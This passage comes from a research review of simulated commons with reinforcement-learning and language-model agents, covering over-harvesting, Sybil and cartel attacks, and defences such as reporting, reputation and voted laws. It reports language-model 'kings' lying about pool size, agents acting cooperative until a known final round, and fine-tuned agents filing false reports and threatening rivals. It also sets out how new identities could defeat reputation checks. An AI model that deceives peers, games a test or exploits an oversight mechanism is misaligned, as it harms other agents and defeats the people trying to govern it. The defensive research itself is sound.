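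### Telling the three cases apart

The most direct way to expose one owner using many identities is to check who owns each agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a legal entity that has passed an identity check, using cryptography to prove that the entity passed without revealing its details. A market could then count owners instead of identities. But someone who controls several companies could still appear as several owners, and independent owners who collude would pass every check.

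The check also fails if an attacker takes over other people's agents. Reid and colleagues count this as a Sybil attack, because one party acts through many identities even though it created none of them. Each hijacked agent would have a valid link to its owner, so fining the owners would punish innocent people.

A platform may not need to know who owns which name if it can limit the total harm those names do. *AgentValve* (2026) limits payments between AI agents in this way, using trust ratings as capacities much as the maximum-flow score described earlier does. As with that score, an attacker gains nothing from extra names that trust only one another. But if honest agents separately trust three colluding principals with $100 each, the three can take $300. The limit therefore works against fake names but does not detect a cartel among trusted agents.

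A reward for informing might break up a real cartel, but it would tempt a single principal controlling all the identities only if it exceeded what they stood to lose in total. If nobody accepts, the platform still can't tell whether it faces one principal, a loyal cartel or a group of innocent agents.

A platform could identify misled agents by removing the suspected attackers' messages from an agent's history and asking it the question again in private. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, only 0.2 percent of honest agents gave the false answer before the discussion started, so most misled agents should return to the right one. An agent with secret instructions to promote the falsehood might keep repeating it, although a capable attacker could recognise the test and answer correctly. The platform would also have to remove messages from honest agents that had already repeated the falsehood.

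## Experiments: over-harvesting and hoarding in simulated commons

A commons can collapse without fake identities or secret agreements, because agents that pursue their own reward may take too much. This has happened repeatedly in simulations with reinforcement learning agents and with language models. In some of them, one agent also drove the others away from a resource or took whatever they had left. These simulations provide much less evidence about hoarding, because their agents can rarely store what they take.

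### Learning to strip an orchard

Perolat and colleagues had Q-learning agents collect apples on a map. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. If agents strip a patch completely, nothing grows there again until the map resets after 1,000 steps. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. Firing brings no direct reward, and the shooter loses some picking time while it aims.

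An agent's own reward is a poor guide to the state of such a group, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is the same score as in the five-agent pool.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. Steady picking throughout an episode scores about 500, while steady picking that strips the map by step 500 scores about 250.
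- Peace is the average number of agents in play, meaning those that nobody has removed with the beam.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were bad at picking apples, which stayed plentiful. They then improved so much that, at the worst point, they stripped the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 episodes, when agents learned to shoot their competitors. At first they did this only when apples were scarce, but later also when apples were plentiful. Efficiency eventually rose slightly above its original level because agents that had been shot couldn't pick apples. The agents hadn't learned restraint, and when Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam used for shooting, harvesting was much less sustainable.

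In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. That agent guarded a small territory, kept a healthy stock of apples there and collected more than the others, which generally stripped the rest of the map. When all agents had the beam, inequality was greater on maps whose walls made an area easy to guard. The first agent to learn to guard such an area could take most of the apples for a long time. On a map where one region had more apples than the others, the other agents never caught up.

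Exclusion creates its own dilemma. After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by using the beam no matter how many others did, so in equilibrium every agent uses it. But average earnings would have been highest if seven agents had not used it.

### Language models in GovSim

The agents in GovSim can talk to one another but can't shoot. Each month, five copies of a language model privately choose their harvests, then see what everyone took and discuss it. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 units and collapses permanently. GovSim also includes a pasture and a river that factories pollute, both with the same regrowth rule as the fishery described earlier.

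Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in 2024, with five runs in each setting. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in only 1. Many of the other models exhausted the resource in the first month.

The agents often emptied the pool quite fairly. Groups of Claude 3 Haiku agents always exhausted it after one month, with an equality score of 91 percent. These agents averaged 20 units each, a fifth of the full pool, whereas harvesting 10 a month would have given each of them 120 over the year. Even GPT-4o agents averaged only 66 units.

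These results are now mainly of historical interest. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that newer small models, notably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the resource, so size no longer reliably predicts which models succeed.

A newer model does not sustain the resource in every version of the game, though. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without discussion, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With an ordinary prompt that asked agents to reason before acting, the resource lasted an average of just over three of the 12 rounds (27 percent). They did not run the same model with discussion, so the effect of removing discussion is unknown for this model. In the original GovSim experiments, communication reduced overuse by 21 percent.

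### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a selfish newcomer would break an established norm. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a sustainable harvest. A fifth then joined without seeing that history, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others.

| Measure | Ordinary group | With greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted 12 months | 53% | 33% |
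| Average survival | 9.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Average harvest per agent | 66 units | 35 units |
| Equality | 94% | 72% |

Survival fell from 8 runs out of 15 to 5, and chance alone would produce a drop at least that large almost one time in four. The fall in equality is more convincing. Some inequality is unavoidable when an agent joins three months late, but if all five agents had shared the sustainable harvest equally from then on, equality over the year would still have been about 95 percent.

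In one successful run, the newcomer took a large harvest in its first month, then cut back after the others discussed the problem with it. The experiment did not include a newcomer that couldn't be persuaded, such as a program with a fixed rule to take as much as possible.

### An agent that can take what is left

The newcomer had the same harvesting rights as everyone else. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power. Four copies of a model share a pool worth $120 for 12 rounds. What they leave doubles each round, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Ordinary agents can take up to $30 each. An agent that takes z when R remains after everyone has harvested earns

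z/3 + R/4

so all four also profit from whatever stays in the pool.

In the "boss" version, one agent moves last and sees what the others took, but has the same limit as they do. In the "king" version, the last agent can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and can lie about it. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

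| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King that can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average equality of payoffs* | *0.99* | *0.95* | *0.89* | *0.79* |

Across all eleven models that Borah tested, the survival rate was 73 percent lower with a king than among equals, and 87 percent lower if the king could lie. Kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds played by the six models in the table. Most understated the pool, which encouraged the others to take less and leave more for the king.

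Borah repeated the king game on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with neutral names replacing "king" and "peasant", words that might have prompted the models to act out a familiar story. The results barely changed. GPT-4o still sustained the pool in every run, and GPT-4o-mini's last mover still took 98 percent of what remained.

GPT-4o-mini's king alone caused the collapse, since its peasants never took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest. With o4-mini, the peasants also over-harvested, exceeding that share in every round, and o4-mini had trouble sustaining the pool even among equals.

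### Larger groups

An agent has less reason to hold back in a large group, because it bears less of the damage it causes. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made it practical to simulate such groups by asking a model for a strategy once and having it turn the strategy into a program. The programs then played 20 rounds in groups of up to 256, without communicating.

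In their commons, each of n agents takes either 1/(2n) or 1/n of the stock. A full stock recovers completely if everyone takes the smaller share, and is gone in one round if everyone takes the larger. When the stock is full, a single agent taking the larger share lowers the next round's stock by 16 percent in a group of four, but by only 0.8 percent in a group of 64. In both cases, that agent doubles its immediate harvest.

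Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for both "collective" and "selfish" strategies. They scored each group's total payoff from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best possible). Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of collective and selfish, but groups of 64 scored only about 50 even when every strategy was collective. The other two models' collective strategies did well at every group size when no selfish strategies were present.

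They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. With groups of four, 56 percent of users ended up with collective strategies and the average score was 91, compared with 19 percent and a score of 15 with groups of 64. Small groups help because some of them happen to contain only collective strategies, which do well enough for others to copy. The figures changed when Willis and colleagues varied how strongly users respond to differences in payoff, but larger groups remained riskier.

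### Failure to foresee or deliberate exploitation

An agent may over-harvest because it doesn't realise that the stock will collapse, or because it expects to gain even if it does. The remedy depends on the reason, since better information can help only in the first case.

Perolat and colleagues trained one apple-picking agent alone on a small map, and it learned to harvest almost optimally. Inability to learn how the resource works is therefore not the main reason that groups over-harvest. Agents in a group have the usual incentive to over-harvest, which can empty the map without any intent to harm among the Q-learners.

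The GovSim results point more towards poor foresight. Piatti and colleagues blame most failures on the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did improved survival. But the prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also includes the harvest above which the resource would shrink. Silverio et al. found that most of the improvement came from such numerical guidance rather than from the moral principle. At least some of these agents were therefore willing to preserve the resource once they knew the limit.

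Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared newer models with a plan that could have worked. Four agents each need 10 kWh of electricity a night and have a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day, which leaves them 11 kWh short as a group. They can draw on a shared reserve that starts at 30 kWh and holds up to 60. If S is the amount in the reserve, it grows each day by

rS(1 − S/60)

as long as heavy use hasn't reduced its capacity. Growth is highest at S = 30. With r = 0.733, the maximum is exactly the 11 kWh that the group needs, and with r = 0.611 it is only 9.17.

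Each agent was told to maintain its own electricity supply and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. The agents couldn't communicate. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 each played ten runs of 24 rounds under each condition. When the reserve's growth could cover demand, the groups preserved it almost perfectly, so they had no general habit of draining it. When growth was at most 9.17 kWh, they practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs.

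The group could have kept the reserve at its point of highest growth by cutting its use by 1.83 kWh a night, which is less than 5 percent of each agent's demand. An empty reserve doesn't regrow, so each agent is then 2.75 kWh short every night. Full demand was 1.20 times the maximum growth. Over the first 12 rounds, GPT-5.4-mini requested 1.04 times the maximum growth and Grok-4.3 requested 1.11 times, so both held back, but not enough. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite requested 1.48 times.

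Selfishness alone doesn't explain why the language models drained the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what would happen if each agent looked after only its own supply. Such agents preserved the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95 per round, but drained it much as the language models did when the factor was 0.90. At 0.95, electricity ten rounds away is worth 60 percent as much as electricity now, compared with 35 percent at 0.90. The language models therefore behaved as if they were impatient, although the calculation covered only simple policies and can't show how the models reached their decisions.

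With more reasoning effort, Gemini's reserve gap, the average shortfall below the level at which the resource grows fastest, fell from 46 to 10 percent. Grok's gap stayed at about 58 percent, and GPT's rose from 39 to 46 percent, though that rise could be due to chance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning, partial understanding of regrowth and failure to coordinate could all produce the same depletion.

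The kings in Borah's game provide the best evidence of deliberate taking, but many of them took so much that they reduced their own earnings. If all four agents take $15 a round, each earns 20 per round, or 240 over the game. A king that instead takes the remaining $75 in the first round earns 25 and destroys the pool. GPT-4o-mini's kings did almost exactly this. Their groups earned 42 in total, while each agent in an equal group earned about 258.

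Borah tested the models' reasoning separately. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable harvest in all 50 test questions, and all six models scored at least 92 percent on questions that asked them to compare a quick gain with a larger long-term one. Borah concludes that the behaviour of powerful agents, not poor reasoning, caused the collapses. But a king that ends up with a tenth of what it could have earned is exploiting the others poorly. GPT-4o-mini didn't apply its test answers when it had the power to take everything.

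GPT-4o and o3 came closer to calculated exploitation. In runs that lasted until the end, their kings took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, when there was no future harvest to protect. By the same arithmetic, this earns a king 245 instead of 240. An agent can therefore look cooperative for most of a test if it is told in advance which round is the last.

Fear is another motive for over-harvesting. Yuan and colleagues argue that an agent that expects others to harvest heavily has a reason to harvest first, much like a player in the Stag Hunt who expects defection. Their results only partly support this. When agents did not predict each other's behaviour, the resource lasted 27 percent of the game. It lasted 16 percent with one prediction method, but 32 and 47 percent with two others.

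### Which experiments test hoarding

None of these experiments tests hoarding in the strict sense of storing a resource while others go without.

| Experiment | Agents | Length | What it tests | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Q-learners, up to 12 | 1,000 steps per episode | Over-harvesting and exclusion | None |
| Piatti and colleagues | 5 language-model agents | 12 months | Over-harvesting, including by a newcomer | None |
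| Yuan and colleagues | 5 language-model agents | 12 rounds | Over-harvesting without discussion | None |
| Borah | 4 language-model agents | 12 rounds | Over-harvesting and seizure by a powerful agent | None |
| Willis and colleagues | 4 to 256 programs written by language models | 20 rounds | Over-harvesting in large groups | None |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | 4 language-model agents | 24 rounds | Over-harvesting under scarcity | Private batteries |

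In most of these experiments, a harvested unit immediately becomes part of the agent's score, so there is no difference between using it and storing it. An agent that takes the whole pool deprives the others, but it has no store to release or sell later.

The energy experiment lets agents store energy, but its rules leave little room for hoarding. An agent must use its own battery before drawing on the shared reserve, and it can request only what it still needs that night. Its daytime surplus is also smaller than its nightly demand, so it can't accumulate much without switching off some of its own appliances. Ng and Shen's barter market also allows storage, but spoilage discourages it.

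Guarding a territory comes closest to hoarding, since the owner keeps others away from apples it isn't eating. But the guarded apples stay on the tree and help more apples grow, unlike stored fish, which can't breed. Exclusion can therefore preserve a stock that hoarding would deplete, even if the excluded agents go equally short in both cases.

A direct test of hoarding would have to record separately what each agent harvests, uses and stores. It could then hold the total harvest at the sustainable level and compare runs with and without storage. If some agents went short only when storage was available, over-harvesting couldn't be the cause. The experimenter would also have to give agents a plausible reason to store, such as uncertain future harvests or the chance to sell later at a higher price, and check whether they kept storing beyond their own needs.

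## Experiments: defences tested in simulated commons

A group can protect a commons by removing offenders, fining them, paying agents to take less or training its members to resist free riders. Researchers have tested all four defences with learning agents, but mostly against individuals that took too much. Only one of the experiments below tested a defence against a coordinated group, and none let an attacker add or replace identities.

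### Reporting and removal

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, adapted the GovSim fishery so that language-model agents can report one another for breaking its norms, such as fishing sustainably and being honest about catches. Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake of up to 3,000 fish for 15 rounds, and each can take up to 100 fish a round. If P fish remain after a harvest, the stock grows by

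0.3 P (1 − P/3000)

Growth is highest at P = 1,500, when it adds 225 fish. With 20 agents, that is about 11 fish each, far below the limit of 100.

Half of the agents were bad. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt used models they had fine-tuned (trained further) on bad advice and insecure code. This training data is unrelated to fishing but makes a model misbehave more generally. In other runs, they prompted the bad agents to win at all costs, hinted that they could misuse reports, or told them outright to do so.

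Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling a report. An agent that the system removes earns nothing for the rest of the game.

| Mechanism | What happens after a report |
|---|---|
| Naive | The system removes the accused agent |
| Checked | A small language model reviews the accused agent's recent actions, and the system removes the agent if the model finds a clear violation |
| Backfire | As in Checked, but the system removes the reporter if the check rejects the report |
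| RepVote | The check takes place only if the reporters' reputations add up to at least 2/3 |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each further false report costs more reputation |

Let v be the number of an agent's reports that the check has confirmed and f the number it has rejected. The agent's reputation is

RepVote: (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

EscRepVote: (2 + v) / [3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)]

The 3 that multiplies the sum is the penalty factor. A new agent has a reputation of 2/3, so its report is enough to trigger a check. Under RepVote, an agent can keep this reputation indefinitely by filing two true reports for every false one. Under EscRepVote, it needs 6 true reports to offset one false report, 18 for two and 36 for three. Because each true report removes its target, no agent in a group of 20 could file 36 of them.

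Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by tracking the share of norm-breakers and the share of compliant agents that it had removed by each round. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The table gives the fishery results by type of bad agent, averaged over eight random seeds.

| Mechanism | Fine-tuned | Told to win at all costs | Given hints to misuse reports | Told to misuse reports |
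|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

The Naive version fails because false reports work as well as true ones and carry no penalty for the reporter. When the bad agents were instructed only to win at all costs, their false reports removed most of the group within three rounds, before over-harvesting could have much effect.

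The fine-tuned agents were less destructive in the fishery, where most of their reports were accurate. Even a bad agent loses fish when others over-harvest, so it has a selfish reason to report over-harvesters truthfully. The same kind of agent filed many more false reports in two other simulations, where agents competed for social media attention or chatbot users. There, an honest rival threatened an agent as much as a dishonest one did, and the Naive version removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

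RepVote's high score against fine-tuned agents may be partly due to chance. Ye and Steinhardt varied EscRepVote's penalty factor in the same setting, with four seeds for each value, and it scored 4.38, 4.47, 8.93 and 5.33 with factors of 1, 3, 5 and 7 respectively. They attribute such isolated peaks to random variation between runs.

Backfire did best against agents with hints or instructions to misuse reports, since each false report that the check rejected removed a bad agent. But it also removes honest agents that make a mistake. In one chatbot setting it scored 0.72, worse than random. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and attacker, so it is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect. In the fishery, its checks processed 6 to 40 percent more text than Checked did against three of the four types of attacker,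 and 31 percent less against the fourth.

### What a new name would undo

The agents in this experiment kept the same names throughout, and Ye and Steinhardt leave changing populations to future work. The study did not test what follows, which is an inference from their formulas.

With a penalty factor of 3, an agent that has filed three false reports and no true ones has an EscRepVote reputation of

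2 / [3 + 3(1 + 2 + 3)] = 2/21, or about 0.095

It would take seven agents with this record to trigger a check. If the agent could return under a new name, its reputation would be 0.667 again and it could trigger a check alone. A false report would still succeed only if the check went wrong, but each new name would give the attacker another try. If the check wrongly confirmed one false report in ten and its errors were independent, an attacker using five new names would have a 41 percent chance of removing an innocent agent.

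Using several names also weakens the escalating penalty, because the penalty applies to each name separately. If an attacker spreads three false reports over three names, each name still has a reputation of 1/3, and any two of them can trigger another check. The attacker could also earn reputation by over-harvesting openly under a disposable name and reporting that name from its main one, and six disposable names would offset one false report.

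Removal is also less effective if the offender can come back under a new name. Giving new names almost no reputation would help against false reports, but the returning offender could still fish. The group could stop that only by limiting how much newcomers harvest, a restriction similar to the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model.

A cartel could divide false reports among its members in the same way, without fake names. Ye and Steinhardt's analysis of reputation leaves out coordinated attacks, although in rare cases their fine-tuned agents sent messages to recruit others to file reports or to threaten competitors.

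### Punishment, imitation and voted norms

In Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, the researchers chose the norms. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had groups of ten agents choose their own. In each round, an agent decides how much effort to put into fishing and consumes a fixed amount. It can also look at what a few others did and punish one of them. Its wealth then changes by

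harvest − consumption − γ (if it punished another agent) − β (if another agent punished it)

An agent starves if its wealth falls below zero. Agents can see how well some of the others are doing and imitate them. They also propose norms in ordinary language and vote for one, and the whole group sees the winning norm before the next round. Gupta and colleagues did not tell the agents how payoffs worked, so they had to learn this from experience.

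In a first set of simulations, Gupta and colleagues used agents with fixed rules. Groups collapsed sooner when punishment was switched off at round 15. Higher penalties generally helped at moderate growth rates, though not steadily. These agents punished because their rules required it, even though it cost them γ. Agents that choose freely may leave this cost to others, and Ng and Shen give this as the reason costly sanctions came last in their barter market.

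Altruistic groups of fixed-rule agents lasted longer than selfish groups when fish grew back slowly, but did worse when fish grew back quickly. It is unclear how much punishment contributed to this, because the text describes altruists as punishing more, but the parameter table in the paper's 2025 version lists a 0 to 10 percent chance of punishing a violation for altruists and a 40 to 50 percent chance for selfish agents.

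Gupta and colleagues then tested language models for up to 50 rounds, ending a run when the stock collapsed or the first agent starved. To find out what sustained cooperation, they removed voting, imitation or both. Groups lasted an average of 27.1 rounds with only voting, 17.6 with only imitation and 16.2 with neither. The average across all versions was 21.0, so groups with both lasted about 23 rounds if the four versions are weighted equally. Imitation therefore seems to have made voting less effective. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copied short-term winners, which in a commons are often the ones that over-harvest.

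Voting without imitation worked best in groups that started out selfish, which lasted 38.2 rounds. Survival took more than restraint, since altruistic groups sometimes harvested too little and starved. It also varied by model, with GPT-4o groups lasting 16.7 rounds under voting alone and groups of the other two models in this test averaging 32.3.

No attacker tried to manipulate these votes. In the fixed-rule version, the norm is the median of the harvest limits that agents propose, which gives some protection. Suppose five honest agents propose limits of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 units, so the median is 6. An attacker with two names that both propose 100 raises the median only to 7, and with four names to 8. With six names, the attacker outnumbers the honest agents and the limit becomes 100. Language-model agents vote on written proposals instead, so an attacker with fewer than half of the names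 could still win if honest agents split their votes.

Unlike most of the commons described earlier, this one lets agents accumulate what they don't consume. An agent could therefore hoard, but the two main measures, survival time and total harvest, don't show whether any did.

### Laws that the agents write themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents much more power over their rules. In GovSim-SelfGovern, five language-model agents share a fishery that regrows by GovSim's rule for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs 7 units a round, saves any surplus in an account, and leaves the game for good if its catch and savings can't cover its needs.

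Agents can propose laws as short Python programs that limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between accounts and a shared treasury, or exile a member. Before a vote, the system runs each law on a copy of the game and summarises its effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round, so agents can't simply ignore it.

Rehm tested eight models under three levels of scarcity, with five runs per model. A run counted as a success if the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had exiled some of its members.

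| Lake capacity | Sustainable harvest at the end | Five agents' needs | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

When fish were plentiful, 30 of 40 runs succeeded with laws, compared with 21 of 40 without them. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21).

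Under the worst scarcity, the final harvest of 28 units feeds exactly four agents, so exiling one member early enough could have saved the rest. Agents often proposed exile but almost never voted for it. Of 118 bills whose summaries named the members to remove, 91 would have removed at least two, often including the bill's own author. Only one of those 91 passed.

Three changes to the rules helped to varying degrees:

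- Letting the models reason at greater length raised success from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. All 11 successful groups had reduced their membership.
- Starting with 100 units in the treasury had the same effect on the success rate, but 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The final shortfall is 7 units a round, so the treasury could have covered it for 14 rounds.
- Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised success to 15 percent, although the difference from majority voting could be due to chance.

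Rehm also found that voters were much more willing to exile an agent if the removal lay in the future. Models voted on different versions of a law from an earlier game. When the summary named an agent that the law would remove at once, 8 percent of votes were in favour. Support rose to 55 percent when the same removal would happen only in a later round, so that the summary showed nobody leaving. Two thirds of the voters who saw the usual summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so a failure to notice it doesn't fully explain the higher support.

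An attacker could write a law that removes honest agents once some future condition holds. No agent in these experiments had instructions to attack, but three colluding agents out of five could pass any law the system accepts. The system raises catch limits that would force an agent into poverty, so a cartel couldn't starve outsiders with a quota. But it allows exile, so the cartel could remove them completely.

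Agents also needed to save in some of these games. When capacity fell to 65, the lake could meet everyone's needs over 12 rounds only if agents stored part of the early harvest. A law against storage would have stopped hoarding but guaranteed that someone starved. A better law would distinguish a reserve that an agent will need from a surplus that it won't, or put the reserve in the treasury.

### Training agents to contest free riders

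The defences so far depend on rules that apply to the whole group. Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, trained the agents themselves to resist exploitation. In this game, one unit of a resource arrives at each step, and each of six agents either claims it or yields. A single claimer gets the whole unit. If m agents claim it, each gets

(1 − c) / m

where c is the share that the conflict wastes. If nobody claims the unit, it goes to the agent that has collected the least. A new unit always arrives, so agents can't over-harvest. The game tests whether they share fairly.

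Savcı measures exploitation by the free-ride factor ρ:

ρ = (defectors' share of everything distributed) / (defectors' share of the agents)

A value of 1 is fair. If five agents always yield and the sixth always claims, the sixth gets everything and ρ is 6.

An agent that has fallen behind can do better by contesting the free rider's claim. With c = 0.5, it gets 0.25 instead of nothing, while the free rider's share drops from 1 to 0.25. With c = 0.9, each gets only 0.05. At c = 1, contesting destroys the unit and both get nothing. The agents also have to judge when to contest, because contesting the claims of partners that take turns fairly would waste the resource.

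Savcı's cooperators all share one neural network, which takes as input how much each agent has collected and how often that agent claims. Training alternates between two stages. First, a new defector learns to exploit the current cooperators and joins a pool of earlier defectors. Then the cooperators train against the whole pool. To test the trained cooperators, Savcı held their behaviour fixed and trained new defectors against them.

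The table gives the free-ride factor for different opponents. The policy in the first three columns trained with up to four defectors in the group, and the policy in the last column trained with up to two.

| Waste c | One adaptive defector | Coalition of two | Coalition of three | One defector that always claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
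| 0.7 | 1.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.60 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 3.93 |

Coalitions gained less per member than a lone defector. Savcı attributes this to there being fewer agents left to yield when more defect. The highest possible ρ also falls, from 6 for one defector to 3 for two and 2 for three. At c = 0.3, one, two and three defectors got 4, 6 and 7 percent of the largest possible gain above a fair share, so the coalitions did slightly better on this measure. The effect disappears at higher levels of waste. Savcı did not test coalitions whose members always claim.

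The last column shows that the policy works mainly by deterrence. Adaptive defectors learned to hold back until the last quarter of the game, when the cooperators had little time left to punish them. The policy can't deter a defector that keeps claiming no matter what happens, and at c = 0.9 such a defector took about two thirds of everything distributed.

With no defector, the cooperators wasted almost none of the resource, and with an adaptive defector they still distributed 83 to 96 percent of it. Larger groups were harder to protect. When Savcı placed cooperators trained in groups of six in a group of 24, a lone defector reached a ρ of 8.8 at c = 0.9, because one agent among 24 barely changed the overall pattern the cooperators watched. They coped much better when one agent in six defected.

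All members of a coalition in these tests shared one policy, so they behaved like one principal with several names. But ρ is calculated as if every name were entitled to a share. If one principal has three of the six names, a "fair" ρ of 1 means it gets half the resource, twice what it would get if the four principals shared equally. The number of names was also fixed, so the tests don't show what happens if the principal registers more.

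### Reputation that agents can see

Another option is to show agents one another's records and let them decide how to respond. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski tried this in a project for the research programme AI Safety Camp. They copied the apple game of Perolat and colleagues and trained ten agents to maximise their own rewards. Each agent could see the reputations of nearby agents. An agent's reputation fell when it picked an apple and rose when it passed one without picking it. The changes were larger for isolated apples, whose loss does the most to prevent regrowth. In some tests, an agent's reputation also fell when it shot another agent with the beam.

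Dougherty and colleagues hoped that agents would learn to shoot those that over-harvested. With reputations, agents shot slightly less often, but total rewards, sustainability and equality hardly changed. It wasn't clear that greedy agents got shot more often than restrained ones. The researchers suspect that the agents behaved too similarly for the reputation scores to be informative. Lowering agents' scores for violence may also have been a mistake, because shooting competitors reduces how heavily the apples are harvested.

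*Gossip Agents* (2026) returns to the same game with a different reputation system, again as an alternative to the beam.

Language-model agents seem to make better use of reputation, at least in simple games. In *CoopEval* (2026), two versions of a reputation system raised the average payoff from 4.56 to 6.55 and 8.00 in one social dilemma, and from 3.67 to 4.89 and 4.96 in another. A language model can understand from the start what a bad record means, whereas Dougherty and colleagues' agents had to learn this by trial and error. But neither game had a stock that agents could exhaust, so the result may not carry over to a commons.

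### Quotas, taxes and contracts

A quota limits each agent's harvest directly. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) describes a simulation by Lapeyrolerie and colleagues in which a reinforcement learning agent acts as the regulator. The agent observes the fish population, sets the quota and receives the resulting catch as its reward. No learning agents do the fishing, so nobody can exceed the quota or claim a second one.

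*Kant-Q* (2026) instead trains the fishers of a simplified GovSim fishery to choose a harvest assuming that they will all take the same amount. Each agent then caught 120 tons over the year, the sustainable maximum. Ordinary Q-learners with a shared reward for the total catch averaged 113 tons, but their shares were unequal (an equality score of 0.70). Kant-Q gets equal shares by choosing one action for everybody. This works if one designer controls all the agents, but an outsider that takes more would break the assumption.

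A planner can also control who gets access. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), a fixed rule or a reinforcement learning agent acts as the planner. It hands out resources from a pool to four people, who decide how much to return. The planner can give a player nothing, which could stop that player from draining the pool, provided they can't come back under another name.

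Taxes can fund payments to agents that maintain a resource others use. Researchers often test them in Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In *LOPT* (2023), a planner learns what to tax and what to subsidise, and can save the revenue for later payments. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tests a simpler scheme in which five harvesters pay a fixed share of their income to up to five cleaners. High tax rates made learning slower and less stable, because harvesters kept less of their income and so had a weaker signal to learn from.

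The cleaners in this scheme split the tax equally, however much each one cleans, which would make fake identities profitable. If the tax raises 50 units for two cleaners, each gets 25. If one of them registers three extra idle names, it collects 40 and the other gets 10. Paying for each piece of work would prevent this, since an idle name would earn nothing.

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) uses payments of this kind. An agent can offer to pay others a set amount for each polluted square of river they clean, and the contract becomes binding if every agent accepts. In complex games, including Cleanup and Harvest (an apple game like that of Perolat and colleagues), selfish agents with contracts did about as well as a single controller running all of them, or better. Payments are automatic, so agents can't break their promises as agents did in Ng and Shen's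 market. But because every agent must accept, one hostile agent could block every contract.

### Which attacks the defences have faced

Most of these experiments study agents that take too much for their own benefit. They only partly test defences against hoarding, because few of the experiments let agents store a surplus and none measured whether storage left others short. In the table, "partly tested" under hoarding means that agents could over-harvest or take more than their share.

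Some of the attacks missing from these experiments have been studied alongside defences in other settings. In the scrip model, adjusting the money supply can offset hoarding, and the Skeptical Guardian instructions reduced the income of a fraudster who used several names. But a designer can't issue more fish to offset hoarding in a fishery. Caution is also less useful there, because a buyer can refuse a bad trade but a fisher can't stop someone else from emptying the lake.

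| Defence | Cartel | Sybil identities | Hoarding | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, checks and removal | Untested | Untested | Partly tested | Removes some honest agents |
| Punishment and voted norms | Untested | Untested | Partly tested | Punishers bear a cost |
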